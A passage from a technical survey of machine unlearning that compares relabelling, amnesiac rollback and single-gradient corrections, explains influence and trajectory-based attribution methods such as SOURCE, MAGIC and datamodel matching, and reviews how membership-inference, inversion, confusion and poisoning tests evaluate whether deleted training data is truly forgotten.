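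Hara and colleagues improved MNIST and CIFAR-10 models by removing the examples that the method had picked out. The backward pass needs the weights from every step, however, so later work on large models often covered only the last epoch. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduced the storage to six checkpoints. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. For a segment of $K$ steps on $N$ examples, the recursion then becomes a geometric series with the sum

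$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(I - (I - \eta H)^K\Big) H^{-1} g$$

where $g$ is the example's gradient. (SOURCE itself replaces the power with a matrix exponential, which is nearly the same for small steps.)

This formula reduces to $\eta K g / N$ in directions where the loss is nearly flat, or if the segment is short. Over $m$ epochs there are $K = mN/b$ steps, so this equals $\eta m g / b$, the single-gradient correction. In sharply curved directions, after many steps, the formula becomes $H^{-1}g/N$, the classical influence function, which has the same form as Goel and Sridhar's correction for document classifiers. A single gradient is therefore a good estimate only in directions that later training hardly affects.

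Bae and colleagues report that SOURCE predicted the effect of retraining without groups of examples better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not finished training or had trained in several stages. Estimates based on a stored training history can still have large errors. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) finds that the largest error in these methods comes from the training configuration, and corrects it with a version derived for AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The error of the approximation itself depends on the learning rate and the length of training, which also appear in Thudi and colleagues' unlearning error.

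### Exact derivatives and where they fail

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each training example a weight, normally 1, and computes the exact derivative of a model's output with respect to all these weights by differentiating through the entire training run. This avoids approximating the Hessian or the optimiser. Removing an example means lowering its weight to 0, so the predicted change in the output is minus that example's derivative, or minus the sum of the derivatives for a group. To save memory, MAGIC stores a few training states and recomputes the others as it works backwards.

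The usual test is to remove many random subsets of the data, retrain without each one, and compare how the actual and predicted changes in loss rank the subsets. The rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and about 0 if the predictions are random guesses. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *MathaMAGICal* on small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch.

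| Training that MAGIC covered | Source | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier on CIFAR-10, full run | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.96 |
| Language model with 2 billion weights, fine-tuning | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.97 |
| Language model with 86 million weights, full run | Lee and colleagues | 0.17 and 0.22 |
| Language model with 152 million weights, 100 steps | Lee and colleagues | 0.86 to 0.99 |

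The best earlier methods reached about 0.25 in the CIFAR-10 test. Ilyas and Engstrom's figures are for removing 1% of the data, and accuracy declined as they removed more, up to 20%. The derivative is exact, but it describes the effect of a very small change in an example's weight, and extrapolating linearly from there to a weight of zero becomes less reliable as more examples are removed.

Lee and colleagues' full run failed for a different reason. Over its 30,518 steps, the backward gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, this compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, while the largest value a standard 32-bit number can hold is about $10^{38}$. About 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size removed the overflow, but the predictions were hardly better than chance. The same kind of growth makes Qiao and colleagues' bound useless when $\rho$ exceeds 1.

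Over short windows, MAGIC clearly outperformed a baseline that multiplies gradients from a single checkpoint. The baseline's correlation was near zero on the same subsets. The single-gradient correction would predict effects in much the same way as the baseline. The comparison isn't a fair test of the correction, because the correction assumes plain SGD, but it suggests that one gradient can miss most of what happens even in a short stretch of training.

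MAGIC also has to fix the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so its predictions apply to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of training examples had almost no correlation with the old one (at most 0.09). Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in how much each example counts, and standard procedures often don't. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the predictions then don't account for what the model learned in those steps.

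Each output needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. This took 15 minutes for one CIFAR-10 test image. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by differentiating weighted combinations of outputs and estimating the individual effects from the results.

### Fitting the model to predicted outputs

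Relabelling lacks a prediction of what a retrained model would output. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2025) uses such predictions as training targets, in a method called datamodel matching.

Before any request, the owner trains many models on random subsets of the data. For each input $x$, a linear regression on their outputs estimates $\beta_i(x)$, the amount that training example $i$ adds to the output. When a request arrives, the owner subtracts the forget set's contributions from the original model's output $f_{w_0}(x)$:

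$$h(x) = f_{w_0}(x) - \sum_{i \in D_f} \beta_i(x)$$

If the network gives a deleted photograph of a couch a logit of 8, and the deleted examples together account for 3 of it, the target is 5. The owner then trains the original network to match $h(x)$ on the forget set and a sample of the retain set by minimising the squared difference between the logits. Each example has its own target, so training can stop at the right point for all of them. If an identical copy of a deleted photograph remains in the retain set, its target should barely differ from the original logit.

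Georgiev and colleagues first tested the matching step with the outputs of real retrained models. They compared 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, and measured how far apart the two distributions of outputs were for each image. Matching came close to full retraining with less than 5% of its computation, while retraining from scratch needed more than 60% of a full run to do as well on the forget set. The results were nearly as good when they replaced the real outputs with predicted ones. Datamodel matching outperformed gradient ascent, further training on the retain set, and a method that combines the two. Its accuracy on test images matched that of the retrained models.

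They also use a linear regression with 400 weights, 100 examples and five deletions to explain why training on the retain set alone works so poorly. Less than 0.01% of the change needed to reach the retrained weights lay in directions that the retained examples could affect. Training on those examples made progress in the other directions only because a penalty slowly shrank all the weights. Matching the right outputs on the forgotten examples directly moved the weights in those other directions.

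The reported computation excludes the many models trained in advance. Georgiev and colleagues argue that the owner trains these models only once and can use them for many requests. For only a few requests, retraining would take less computation. They also found that TRAK, an attribution method that needs less computation, still gave effective unlearning. MAGIC could supply more accurate targets for a particular model, but it needs at least as much computation as three training runs per output, so 500 targets would take at least as much as 1,500 runs unless the owner combined them.

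## The three methods side by side

Replaying training can account for a forgotten example's effect on later updates, but it often takes nearly as much computation as retraining. Relabelling, amnesiac rollback and the single-gradient correction take less computation because they don't try to reconstruct that effect. In a one-weight model, we can see how far each of these three methods ends up from the retrained result.

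### One weight, two examples

Take the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - x)^2$, a learning rate of 0.1, batches of one and a starting weight of 0. The forgotten example is $x^* = 10$ and the retained example is 0. Each step moves the weight a tenth of the way towards the current example. Two epochs in the order 10, 0, 10, 0 give

$$0 \to 1 \to 0.9 \to 1.81 \to 1.629$$

Without $x^*$, training uses only the retained example and the weight stays at 0, so an ideal unlearning method would return the weight from 1.629 to 0.

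| Method | Change to the weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 1.629 |
| Rollback | −1.910 | −0.281 |
| Single-gradient correction | −2.000 | −0.371 |
| Relabelling $x^*$ as −10, one step | −1.163 | 0.466 |
| Relabelling $x^*$ as −10, two steps | −2.210 | −0.581 |

The forgotten example $x^*$ added 1 to the weight on its first visit and 0.91 on its second, and rollback subtracts both. But the retained example meanwhile reduced the weight by 0.1 and then by 0.181, only because $x^*$ had moved it away from 0. Rollback doesn't undo these two reductions, so its error is their sum, 0.281.

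The single-gradient correction leaves them in place too. It also uses the gradient at the initial weight for both visits, so it subtracts 1 twice, although the second visit added only 0.91. The extra 0.09 raises the error to 0.371. The version that uses the gradient at the final weight does better here, subtracting 1.674 with the same multiplier and ending at −0.045.

Relabelling does not use the training history. It pulls the weight towards an arbitrary wrong target, and the second step takes it past the retrained weight of 0. A single step with a learning rate of 0.14 would land exactly on 0, but the owner would need to know the retrained weight to choose that rate. Further steps would move the weight towards −10, or it would settle near −5 if the owner alternated them with steps on the retained example.

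Repair training would help after any of the corrections, and also without one, because each step on the retained example shrinks the remaining error by 10%. Seventeen steps bring the uncorrected weight down to 0.272, slightly closer to 0 than rollback gets. An experiment that combines a correction with repair training therefore needs a comparison with repair training alone.

With a small change to the example, rollback becomes less accurate than the single-gradient correction. Suppose the retained example is 4 instead of 0, and both examples share one batch that the owner uses twice. Training ends at 1.33, and retraining without $x^*$ gives 0.76. Rollback undoes both updates and returns the weight to 0, while the single-gradient correction gives 0.33. Rollback's error is now 0.76, compared with 0.43 for the single-gradient correction and 0.57 for no correction. In a deep network, dozens of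 retained examples may share each batch, and the curvature changes as the weights move, so the ranking in a one-weight model may not hold.

### Requirements and costs

The table compares what the methods need and what they can offer.

| | Relabelling | Amnesiac rollback | Single-gradient correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage from the start of training | None | Every update and an index of batches | Initial weights and training settings |
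| Forgotten data at deletion | Needed for further training | Not needed, only their batch numbers | Needed for one gradient per example |
| Retained data at deletion | Needed in practice | Only for repair training | Not needed |
| Compute | Usually a few epochs | Subtractions and any repair training | One gradient per example |
| Damage to other data | Mainly to similar examples | To whatever the same batches taught | Probably small for one record, less certain for many |
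| Suitable request | Many examples or a whole category | A few records, in about 1% of batches or fewer | A few records, after a short run of plain SGD |
| Guarantee | None | None | A weak bound under strict assumptions |

The storage requirements are far apart. In the earlier ResNet18 example, the update log takes about 350 GB and the initial weights 45 MB.

Rezaei and colleagues argue that an approximate method is feasible only if its running time grows with the size of the forget set, not the whole dataset. The relabelling method of Graves and colleagues fails this requirement because every epoch also goes through all the retained examples. The next table compares the three methods on the same ResNet18 example, with 50,000 images, batches of 64 and ten epochs. The original training run computed 500,000 gradients, counting one per image per epoch.

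| Images to forget | Relabelling, per epoch | Rollback | Single-gradient correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 50,000 gradients | 10 subtractions (0.45 GB of log) | 1 gradient |
| 100, scattered | About 50,000 gradients | About 940 subtractions (42 GB) | 100 gradients |
| 5,000, a whole category | 50,000 gradients | Nearly all 7,820 subtractions (350 GB) | 5,000 gradients |

The single-gradient correction takes little compute even for a whole category, but an error that hardly matters for one record could become large at that scale. The correction would add up 5,000 gradients from an untrained network, each of which ignores how training later changed the gradient on that image.

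Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, timed SGD unrolling and relabelling (under the name "Amnesiac Unlearning") when deleting a random 5% of the training data, each on the same six combinations of network and dataset. SGD unrolling took 2% to 8% as long as retraining, and relabelling 3% to 32%. On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, SGD unrolling took 27 seconds, relabelling 39 and retraining 424. Their version of SGD unrolling records gradients during additional training, so computing the correction directly from the formula might be faster.

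Other measurements of relabelling vary more. In *Models Designed to Forget* (2026), a baseline called "Amnesiac" took 760 seconds on CIFAR-10, about as long as 4.4 epochs of ordinary training. This baseline is presumably relabelling, since subtracting a few updates takes seconds. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (2024) gives 1,025 seconds for an "Amnesiac" deletion of the category "baby" and 2,149 for retraining. But it also gives 443 seconds for the untouched network, so the times seem to include fixed overhead. With 443 seconds subtracted from both times, the deletion took about a third as long as retraining.

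These savings are large as percentages but often amount to only minutes. According to *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), approximate methods ran roughly ten to a hundred times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but retraining took only 8 to 12 minutes.

The damage from rollback depends on the share of batches affected, and in a small dataset one record can affect more than the 1% that Graves and colleagues consider safe. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* tested rollback on networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images in batches of 32. Each epoch had 32 batches, so removing one image meant subtracting about 3% of the updates. Without repair training, average accuracy on the other training images fell from 100% to 60%.

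There is less evidence about damage from SGD unrolling's single-gradient correction. In Liu and colleagues' six tests, test accuracy after unrolling differed from the retrained network's by 0.1 to 5.2 percentage points. The range for relabelling was almost the same, and each method came closer to the retrained network's accuracy in three of the tests.

None of the methods has a useful guarantee for a deep network. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) notes that methods such as relabelling usually have no theoretical limit on how far the resulting model can be from a retrained one, and that their performance can change sharply with the settings. Thudi and colleagues' bound applies only to the single-gradient correction, and only under assumptions that ordinary training violates.

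Graves and colleagues suggest combining their methods with differential privacy if an owner needs a guarantee, but that guarantee weakens as more people ask for deletions. Thudi and colleagues cite a result by Sekhari and colleagues that the guarantee remains meaningful for only about $n/\sqrt{d}$ deletions, up to a constant, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ the number of weights. For ResNet18 and 50,000 images, $n/\sqrt{d}$ is about 15.

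### The original accuracy tests

Graves and colleagues tested relabelling and rollback on ResNet18 networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-100. As a baseline, they continued training the existing network without the sensitive data. They measured accuracy on the data to be removed (the target data) and on all other data, then attacked the networks with membership inference and model inversion.

On MNIST, accuracy on the target digit fell slowly with continued training and very quickly with the other two methods. However, the comparison was uneven because the researchers limited the digit to 100 training examples for rollback and mention no such limit for the other methods. If the limit applied only to rollback, that network was trained on far fewer examples of the digit, so there was less to unlearn.

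The differences were clearer on CIFAR-100. After ten epochs of continued training, the network still classified about 40% of the target data correctly. With relabelling, accuracy on the target data was very low within two epochs and almost zero after five. Rollback immediately removed the network's ability to recognise the target data. Accuracy on the other data stayed high with relabelling and continued training. It fell after rollback, but repair training restored it.

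How bad the 40% is depends on whether the target data were a whole category or scattered images. A network retrained without a whole category would score zero on it. The results appear to concern one category, as on MNIST, but Graves and colleagues don't state how many images they removed. They report that rollback affected 6% of the batches. A full CIFAR-100 category has 500 training images, and removing that many at random would affect 6% of the batches only if each batch held about six images. If the batches were a more usual size, Graves and colleagues must have removed far fewer than 500 images or grouped them together.

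### Membership inference

For the membership tests, the researchers trained a network on CIFAR-100 for ten epochs and chose a set of individual training images to remove. They then measured the attack's recall, the share of those images that the attack identified as training data.

| Stage | Continued training without the images | Relabelling | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
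| After deletion, before further training | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0 |
| After 1 epoch | 0.092 | 0 | 0 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.059 | 0 | 0 |
| After 3 epochs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recall fell to zero as soon as the researchers subtracted the updates, after one epoch of relabelling, and after three epochs of continued training. In the second row, only subtracting the updates has an effect because the other two methods have so far changed only the dataset.

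The unrounded figures in Graves and colleagues' paper match 116, 11 and 7 images out of 119, so the set probably contained 119 images. With a sample of that size, a measured recall of zero is compatible with a true recall of up to about 2.5%.

The table is weak evidence that either new method removes information better than ordinary training, since this baseline also defeats the membership attack completely after three epochs. Graves and colleagues reject the baseline as too slow and insufficient to prevent leaks, but its only disadvantage in the membership results is that it needs two more epochs than relabelling. The attack may be easy to defeat, because the small differences it relies on can fade long before the network loses what it learned from the images.

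Recall also doesn't account for false positives. An attack that labelled every image as training data would have a recall of 1 but reveal nothing. Graves and colleagues report no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how well the attack worked even before the deletion.

The right recall after deletion is also unknown, because the experiment didn't include a network retrained from scratch. If false alarms were as common here as in Foster and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, a recall of zero would be a sign of overshooting. Retraining one network would have added only about 6% to the training, since the attack already required sixteen shadow models, trained for ten epochs each, in addition to the target network.

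Measuring the attack's recall on the training images that were not removed would also have been useful. Rollback can damage the whole network until repair training restores it. If the network became less confident about all its training images, the attack might stop recognising any of them. A recall of zero on the removed images would then reflect general damage rather than selective forgetting. The same check would help with relabelling, although accuracy on the other data stayed high under that method.

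The attack's classifiers had also been trained only on shadow models that had not gone through a deletion, so they had never seen the unusual outputs that wrong labels can produce. They may have treated those outputs as signs of an image outside the training data. An attacker who knew which method the owner used could instead train the classifiers on networks that method had been applied to. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that an attack can fail because of poor settings or an unsuitable attack model, and that a later attack may succeed. It therefore calls a failed attack necessary but not sufficient for successful unlearning. Even "necessary" is slightly too strong, since a retrained network can also trigger the attack.

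When Thudi and colleagues reran rollback, a lower membership score did not reliably go with a smaller distance from the retrained weights, which adds to these doubts.

### The inverted images of a 3

In the inversion tests, Graves and colleagues tried to reconstruct the digit 3 from MNIST networks after 1, 5 and 10 epochs of further training. All the networks started from the same trained state. The attacker had the current weights but no earlier version of the network, and didn't know what each category represented. An attack succeeded if the reconstructed image revealed what the category was.

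With continued training, the 3 was still somewhat recognisable after ten epochs. Relabelling made the pictures useless almost immediately. After rollback, they were dark and jumbled but still seemed vaguely shaped like a 3. Further training on the other digits made them almost unrecognisable by the fifth epoch.

That hint is hard to weigh. The researchers ran several attacks on each network, selected the pictures that looked most like a 3, and judged them by eye. Unlike the attacker they describe, they knew which digit to look for. People who know the answer can easily see a faint digit in noise, especially after choosing the best of several pictures.

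The way rollback works is another reason for caution. The paper describes the removed digit as a tenth of the learned data, and undoing that much would return the network nearly to its random starting weights, which should contain no trace of a 3. Either some of the digit's influence survived in the few remaining updates, or the resemblance was accidental. Showing people pictures from an untrained network and from one trained without 3s, without telling them which was which, could have helped settle the question.

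The good result for relabelling is also weaker than it looks. Inversion searches for an image that raises the network's output for "3", and relabelling trains the network not to give that output for real 3s. The attack can therefore fail even if earlier layers still represent the digit well, as Habbati and colleagues found for deleted CIFAR-10 categories. Other attacks try to identify which category an owner deleted, and *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tests them on networks corrected with random labels and "amnesiac" unlearning.

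Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh say they know of no comprehensive way to measure how much private data a network can leak. Their released code includes notebooks for both attacks, so other researchers could add the missing comparisons.

### Which method to use

Graves and colleagues recommend rollback for deleting a single record or a small set, and relabelling for larger deletions. They also suggest relabelling for owners who don't have the storage for the log. They base this advice partly on the inverted 3s, which they take as a sign that rollback is a poor choice for deleting a whole category.

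The advice about size is sound even without that evidence, because rollback does more damage when it affects a larger share of batches. The experiments show that rollback changes the attack's output on the removed images and, when it affects few batches, leaves overall accuracy mostly intact. But they don't establish that rollback removes a single record accurately.

Thudi and colleagues later published the single-gradient correction. It could replace rollback for small requests if the owner kept the initial weights and trained with plain SGD, preferably in a short fine-tuning run.

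The owner of a network like those in the original experiments could also just retrain it without the sensitive data. The network in the membership tests had trained for only ten epochs, so five epochs of relabelling would have taken about half as long as retraining.

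## Tests against retrained models

Graves and colleagues' recall table includes no network retrained from scratch, so a recall of zero cannot be compared with what retraining would give. Later researchers have trained hundreds of such networks, because the more sensitive tests need many of them. Most of this work tests relabelling and related methods. Much less of it tests rollback, and almost none tests the single-gradient correction.

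### What an average attack misses

A membership inference attack can apply one rule to many examples or a separate rule to each. Graves and colleagues took the first approach, training one classifier per category on the outputs for many different images. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) calls this a population attack and shows that it makes unlearning look more private than it is.

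This happens because some images are much easier to classify than others. Suppose networks that never trained on photograph A give its correct label a probability of 98%, while networks that have unlearned it give 88%. For photograph B, the figures are 88% and 98% respectively. The method has removed too much of A's influence and too little of B's. If an attacker pools the photographs, unlearned images and images that were never in the training data both produce outputs of 88% and 98%, so no single rule for all the photographs can do better than guessing. But an attacker who knows what to expect for each photograph can tell the two cases apart almost every time.

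### One attack for each example

Hayes and colleagues' attack, U-LiRA, is an unlearning version of the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). For an example $x$ with label $y$, it works as follows:

1. The attacker draws many training sets that contain $x$, trains a network on each, and applies the unlearning method to remove $x$.
2. The attacker also trains many networks without $x$.
3. For every network, the attacker records the probability $p$ of the correct label and rescales it to $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
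4. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values from the unlearned networks, with mean $\mu_u$ and standard deviation $\sigma_u$, and another to those from the retrained networks, with $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$.
5. The attacker computes the same value, $o$, for the network under attack and compares the two likelihoods:

$$P(\text{unlearned}) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_r,\sigma_r^2)}$$

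For photograph A, the rescaled means are about 2.0 after unlearning and 3.9 after retraining. If both standard deviations are 0.5 and the network under attack gives the correct label a probability of 92%, the formula gives a probability of about 98% that the network has unlearned A. Over many networks, the attack would be right about 97% of the time.

If unlearned and retrained networks gave the same distribution of outputs, U-LiRA would be right half the time. It is therefore close to a direct test of the definition of unlearning, although it uses only one output per example. The attacker has to know the training procedure, the unlearning method and the data, which Hayes and colleagues admit is unrealistic in most settings. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) separates attacks meant for evaluation, which typically assume such a powerful attacker, from those meant to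 model a real threat.

### What U-LiRA found

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet18 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. They unlearned 40 different sets of 200 dog pictures from each network, which made 10,240 unlearned networks per method. Half of these supplied the distributions and the other half served as targets. For every dog picture, 128 networks had unlearned it and 128 had never trained on it. They tested seven methods, including gradient ascent and continued training on the retain set, but not relabelling or rollback.

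Before unlearning, a population attack and U-LiRA were both more than 78% accurate. After unlearning with the two best methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks close to guessing, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times the population attack's. The methods ranked similarly under both attacks, so the population attack, which needs less compute, may be good enough for choosing between methods, but not for judging how private the chosen one is.

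Every method also made some forgotten pictures easier to identify than before. U-LiRA also did better on nearly 70% of the retained pictures after a method that combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set. One person's deletion request can therefore reduce the privacy of people who did not request deletion.

The researchers repeated the test on the language model PaLM 2, which they fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 invented ones. The invented examples were random strings, private facts about fictional people, and false answers to simple questions. They then tried to unlearn one of these groups. U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below about 80%, except on the random strings, where it dropped sharply after two epochs of unlearning. It then recovered because the model had begun to assign the strings a lower probability than a model not trained on them would.

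Relabelling has the same stopping problem, and knowing the right stopping point did not solve it. Hayes and colleagues tried dropping each string from the unlearning batches once its probability had fallen to the average for models that never trained on it. The probabilities of many dropped strings kept falling because unlearning the remaining strings affected them too. U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75%. Datamodel matching trains every forgotten example towards its own target instead of only stopping.

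U-LiRA can also miss incomplete unlearning, for instance when unlearning produces two clusters of outputs, which its normal distributions fit poorly. In an artificial example, the attack's accuracy was about 58%, and a more flexible fit raised it to nearly 80%. U-LiRA is also limited by the compute it needs. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a version that needs less, but still uses 128 base networks to estimate the distributions and another 128 to test the attack.

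### Scores for relatives of relabelling

RMIA, short for robust membership inference attack, needs fewer models. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) explains the difference: LiRA compares the target network with other networks that did or did not train on the example, while RMIA compares the target's response to the example with its responses to other examples. Mirlach and colleagues used a version with four reference networks, all trained on the retain set alone. The score of an image is

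$$\log p_w(y \mid x) - \log \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k(y \mid x)$$

where $p_w$ is the probability from the network under attack and $p_k$ the probability from reference network $k$. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten image scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so the goal is 50%. Swin-T is a transformer-based classifier, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 categories of photographs.

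| Network | CIFAR-10, ResNet18: 1% deleted | 10% | 50% | Tiny-ImageNet, Swin-T: 1% deleted | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% | 59.5% | 56.4% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 79.7% |
| Retrained | 50.0% | 50.2% | 50.2% | 49.8% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Continued training on the retain set | 54.8% | 53.9% | 52.4% | 62.5% | 62.4% | 61.5% |
| SalUn | 50.1% | 53.5% | 52.8% | 46.4% | 55.8% | 58.0% |
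| AMUN | 44.2% | 52.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 55.4% | 59.4% |
| Untrained teacher | 49.9% | 51.8% | 49.3% | 25.0% | 28.2% | 38.5% |
| ReGUn | 48.9% | 51.0% | 52.1% | 45.1% | 49.9% | 47.9% |

The methods are hard to tell apart on CIFAR-10, where even the original network scores only about 60% and SalUn's score for the 1% deletion has a standard deviation of 3.3 points over three runs. The Tiny-ImageNet results are more informative. SalUn, which puts random labels on the forget set and updates selected weights, lowered the score for a 10% deletion from 86.4% to 55.8%. That is closer to the retrained network's score than continued training alone came, but SalUn's test accuracy was 49.9%, compared with 59.3% for the retrained network.

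A score far below 50% is also a leak, because the attacker can reverse the guess. Chundawat and colleagues' method, which copies an untrained teacher's outputs on the forget set, scored 25.0% after the 1% deletion on Tiny-ImageNet. By reversing each guess, the attacker would rank a forgotten image and an unseen one correctly 75% of the time, an example of the Streisand effect. Accuracy did not reveal this leak, since the network classified 63.7% of the forgotten images and 60.6% of the test images correctly, close to the 61.5% and 60.9% after retraining.

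A score near 50% is weaker evidence than it looks. RMIA adjusts for each image's difficulty, but the final score pools all the images, so opposite errors can cancel, as they would in the earlier example, where photograph A would score too low and photograph B too high. Yu and colleagues found that SalUn makes both errors, so its 50.1% on CIFAR-10 could result from the same cancellation.

In a dissertation, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny tested class deletion by running U-LiRA on ResNet18 networks after removing one CIFAR-10 class. The attack's accuracy ranged from 67.7% to 98.3% across twelve results. The dissertation's own methods had the lowest figures, but even the best was well above 50%. However, the attack used only three unlearned and three retrained shadow models, very few for fitting a distribution. The right reference score can also be unclear when a whole class is removed. *Machine Unlearning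 in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* reports that ordinary LiRA gave a retrained network a score near zero, possibly because the network could not recognise the class at all.

### The Deep Unlearn benchmark

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of relabelling. It compared 18 methods on five image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and UTKFace, where the task is to estimate a person's age group. ResNet18 was used on all five and TinyViT, a small transformer, on all but UTKFace, for nine combinations of dataset and network. Each method had to forget a random 10% of the training images, starting from ten differently initialised networks. The benchmark leaves out rollback because it covers only methods that work on a trained network without preparation.

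Their version of relabelling, "successive random labels", draws new labels every epoch from all the categories, including the true one, and trains on the retain set at the same time. They judged methods in two ways. The first adds up the relative differences between the unlearned and the retrained network's accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets. The second takes the accuracy $a$ of a population attack based on the loss and computes

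$$1 - \lvert 2a - 1 \rvert$$

This value is 1 when the attack does no better than guessing. For every combination, they sorted the methods into best, average and worst groups, then ranked the methods by how often each was in the best group.

Relabelling was in the best group in five of nine combinations for accuracy and six of nine for the attack. Its official ranks are fifth and fourth, but because methods can share a rank, eight methods placed ahead of it on each measure, putting it about ninth of 18. SalUn did slightly better on both measures. Continuing to train on the retain set also did better on both, and tied for first on accuracy. Cadet and colleagues conclude that comparing a new method only with relabelling or gradient ascent is too easy a test.

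The ResNet18 results show the direction of the error:

| Dataset | Forget set, original | Forget set, relabelled | Forget set, retrained | Test set, relabelled | Test set, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| FashionMNIST | 100% | 97% | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 93% | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98% | 55% | 55% | 52% | 55% |
| UTKFace | 100% | 80% | 75% | 73% | 76% |

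In Cadet and colleagues' tests, relabelling matched the retrained network's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-100 images but forgot too little on the other datasets. In Foster and colleagues' comparison for selective synaptic dampening, relabelling forgot too much, leaving the "amnesiac" network's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 images about 35 percentage points below the retrained network's. Foster and colleagues deleted 100 images and Cadet and colleagues 4,250, but tuning may explain more of the difference in results than the number of images deleted. Cadet and colleagues ran unlearning on 300 networks per method and combination to find good settings.

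That search compared each candidate's accuracy with the retrained network's. An owner without a retrained network couldn't run it, so the benchmark shows how well relabelling can work when a retrained network is available to guide the search. The reported speeds, such as 3.7 times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-100, don't include the time spent on the search.

The CIFAR-10 row also shows how a population attack can make relabelling look more effective than it is. The attack was right 49% of the time, which counts as nearly perfect unlearning. Yet the relabelled network classified 93% of the forgotten images correctly and only 84% of the test images. An attacker who guessed "forgotten" whenever the network was right would be correct on 93% of the forgotten images and 16% of an equal number of test images, or 54.5% overall. The benchmark's attack uses a single threshold to separate high losses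 from low ones. Wrong labels probably leave the network correct but unconfident on many forgotten images, which gives them middling losses that one threshold can't isolate.

Cadet and colleagues ran U-LiRA on the best-performing methods and named two that resisted it. One resets the weights with the smallest gradients, and the other transposes the filters in the network's convolutional layers. Both then repair this deliberate damage by training on the retain set. Cadet and colleagues don't list relabelling among the resistant methods.

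### Swapped labels and poisoned data

A membership attack relies on small differences in a model's confidence. In two other tests, researchers plant something in the training data that has a more visible effect, then use the unlearning method to try to remove it.

*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) proposed the interclass confusion test. The tester picks two categories, such as cats and dogs, and swaps the labels on some of their training images. A network trained on these data confuses the two categories unusually often. The swapped images are the forget set, and a network retrained without them makes only the ordinary number of mistakes. If the unlearned network confuses cats and dogs more often than the retrained one, on new pictures as well as on the swapped ones, the swapped images still influence it. According to Cadet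 and colleagues, the paper found that changing only a network's final layer is often not enough for unlearning.

Good unlearning raises accuracy in this test, so a method can't pass just by making the network worse. This makes the test hard for relabelling. When a cat picture has been mislabelled "dog" for the test, relabelling replaces "dog" with a random choice from the other nine CIFAR-10 categories. The new label is "cat" one time in nine, and otherwise it is another wrong label, such as "truck" or "frog". Relabelling therefore weakens the planted confusion between cats and dogs but adds new errors.

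*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) tests unlearning methods on poisoned data. An attacker who poisons a dataset alters some training examples to make the resulting model misbehave, for example on one chosen input. Retraining without those examples removes the misbehaviour, so successful unlearning should remove it too. In one variant, the researchers add a little random noise to some of the training images, keep a copy of the noise, and then check whether the unlearned network still responds to it more than chance would explain. The methods they tested failed to remove the effects of poisoning from image classifiers and language models, even with a generous amount of computation.

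Poisoning is a demanding test because the attacker designs the examples to have a much larger effect than ordinary records. But a developer who discovers poisoned data needs to remove that effect, and a method that passes a population attack may not do so.

### Rollback on a synthetic task

In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (November 2026), Luo, Yin and colleagues included rollback in a test of whether a method can delete any record that someone might request, not only those in a chosen forget set. The test requires one retrained model per record, so they used a very small task.

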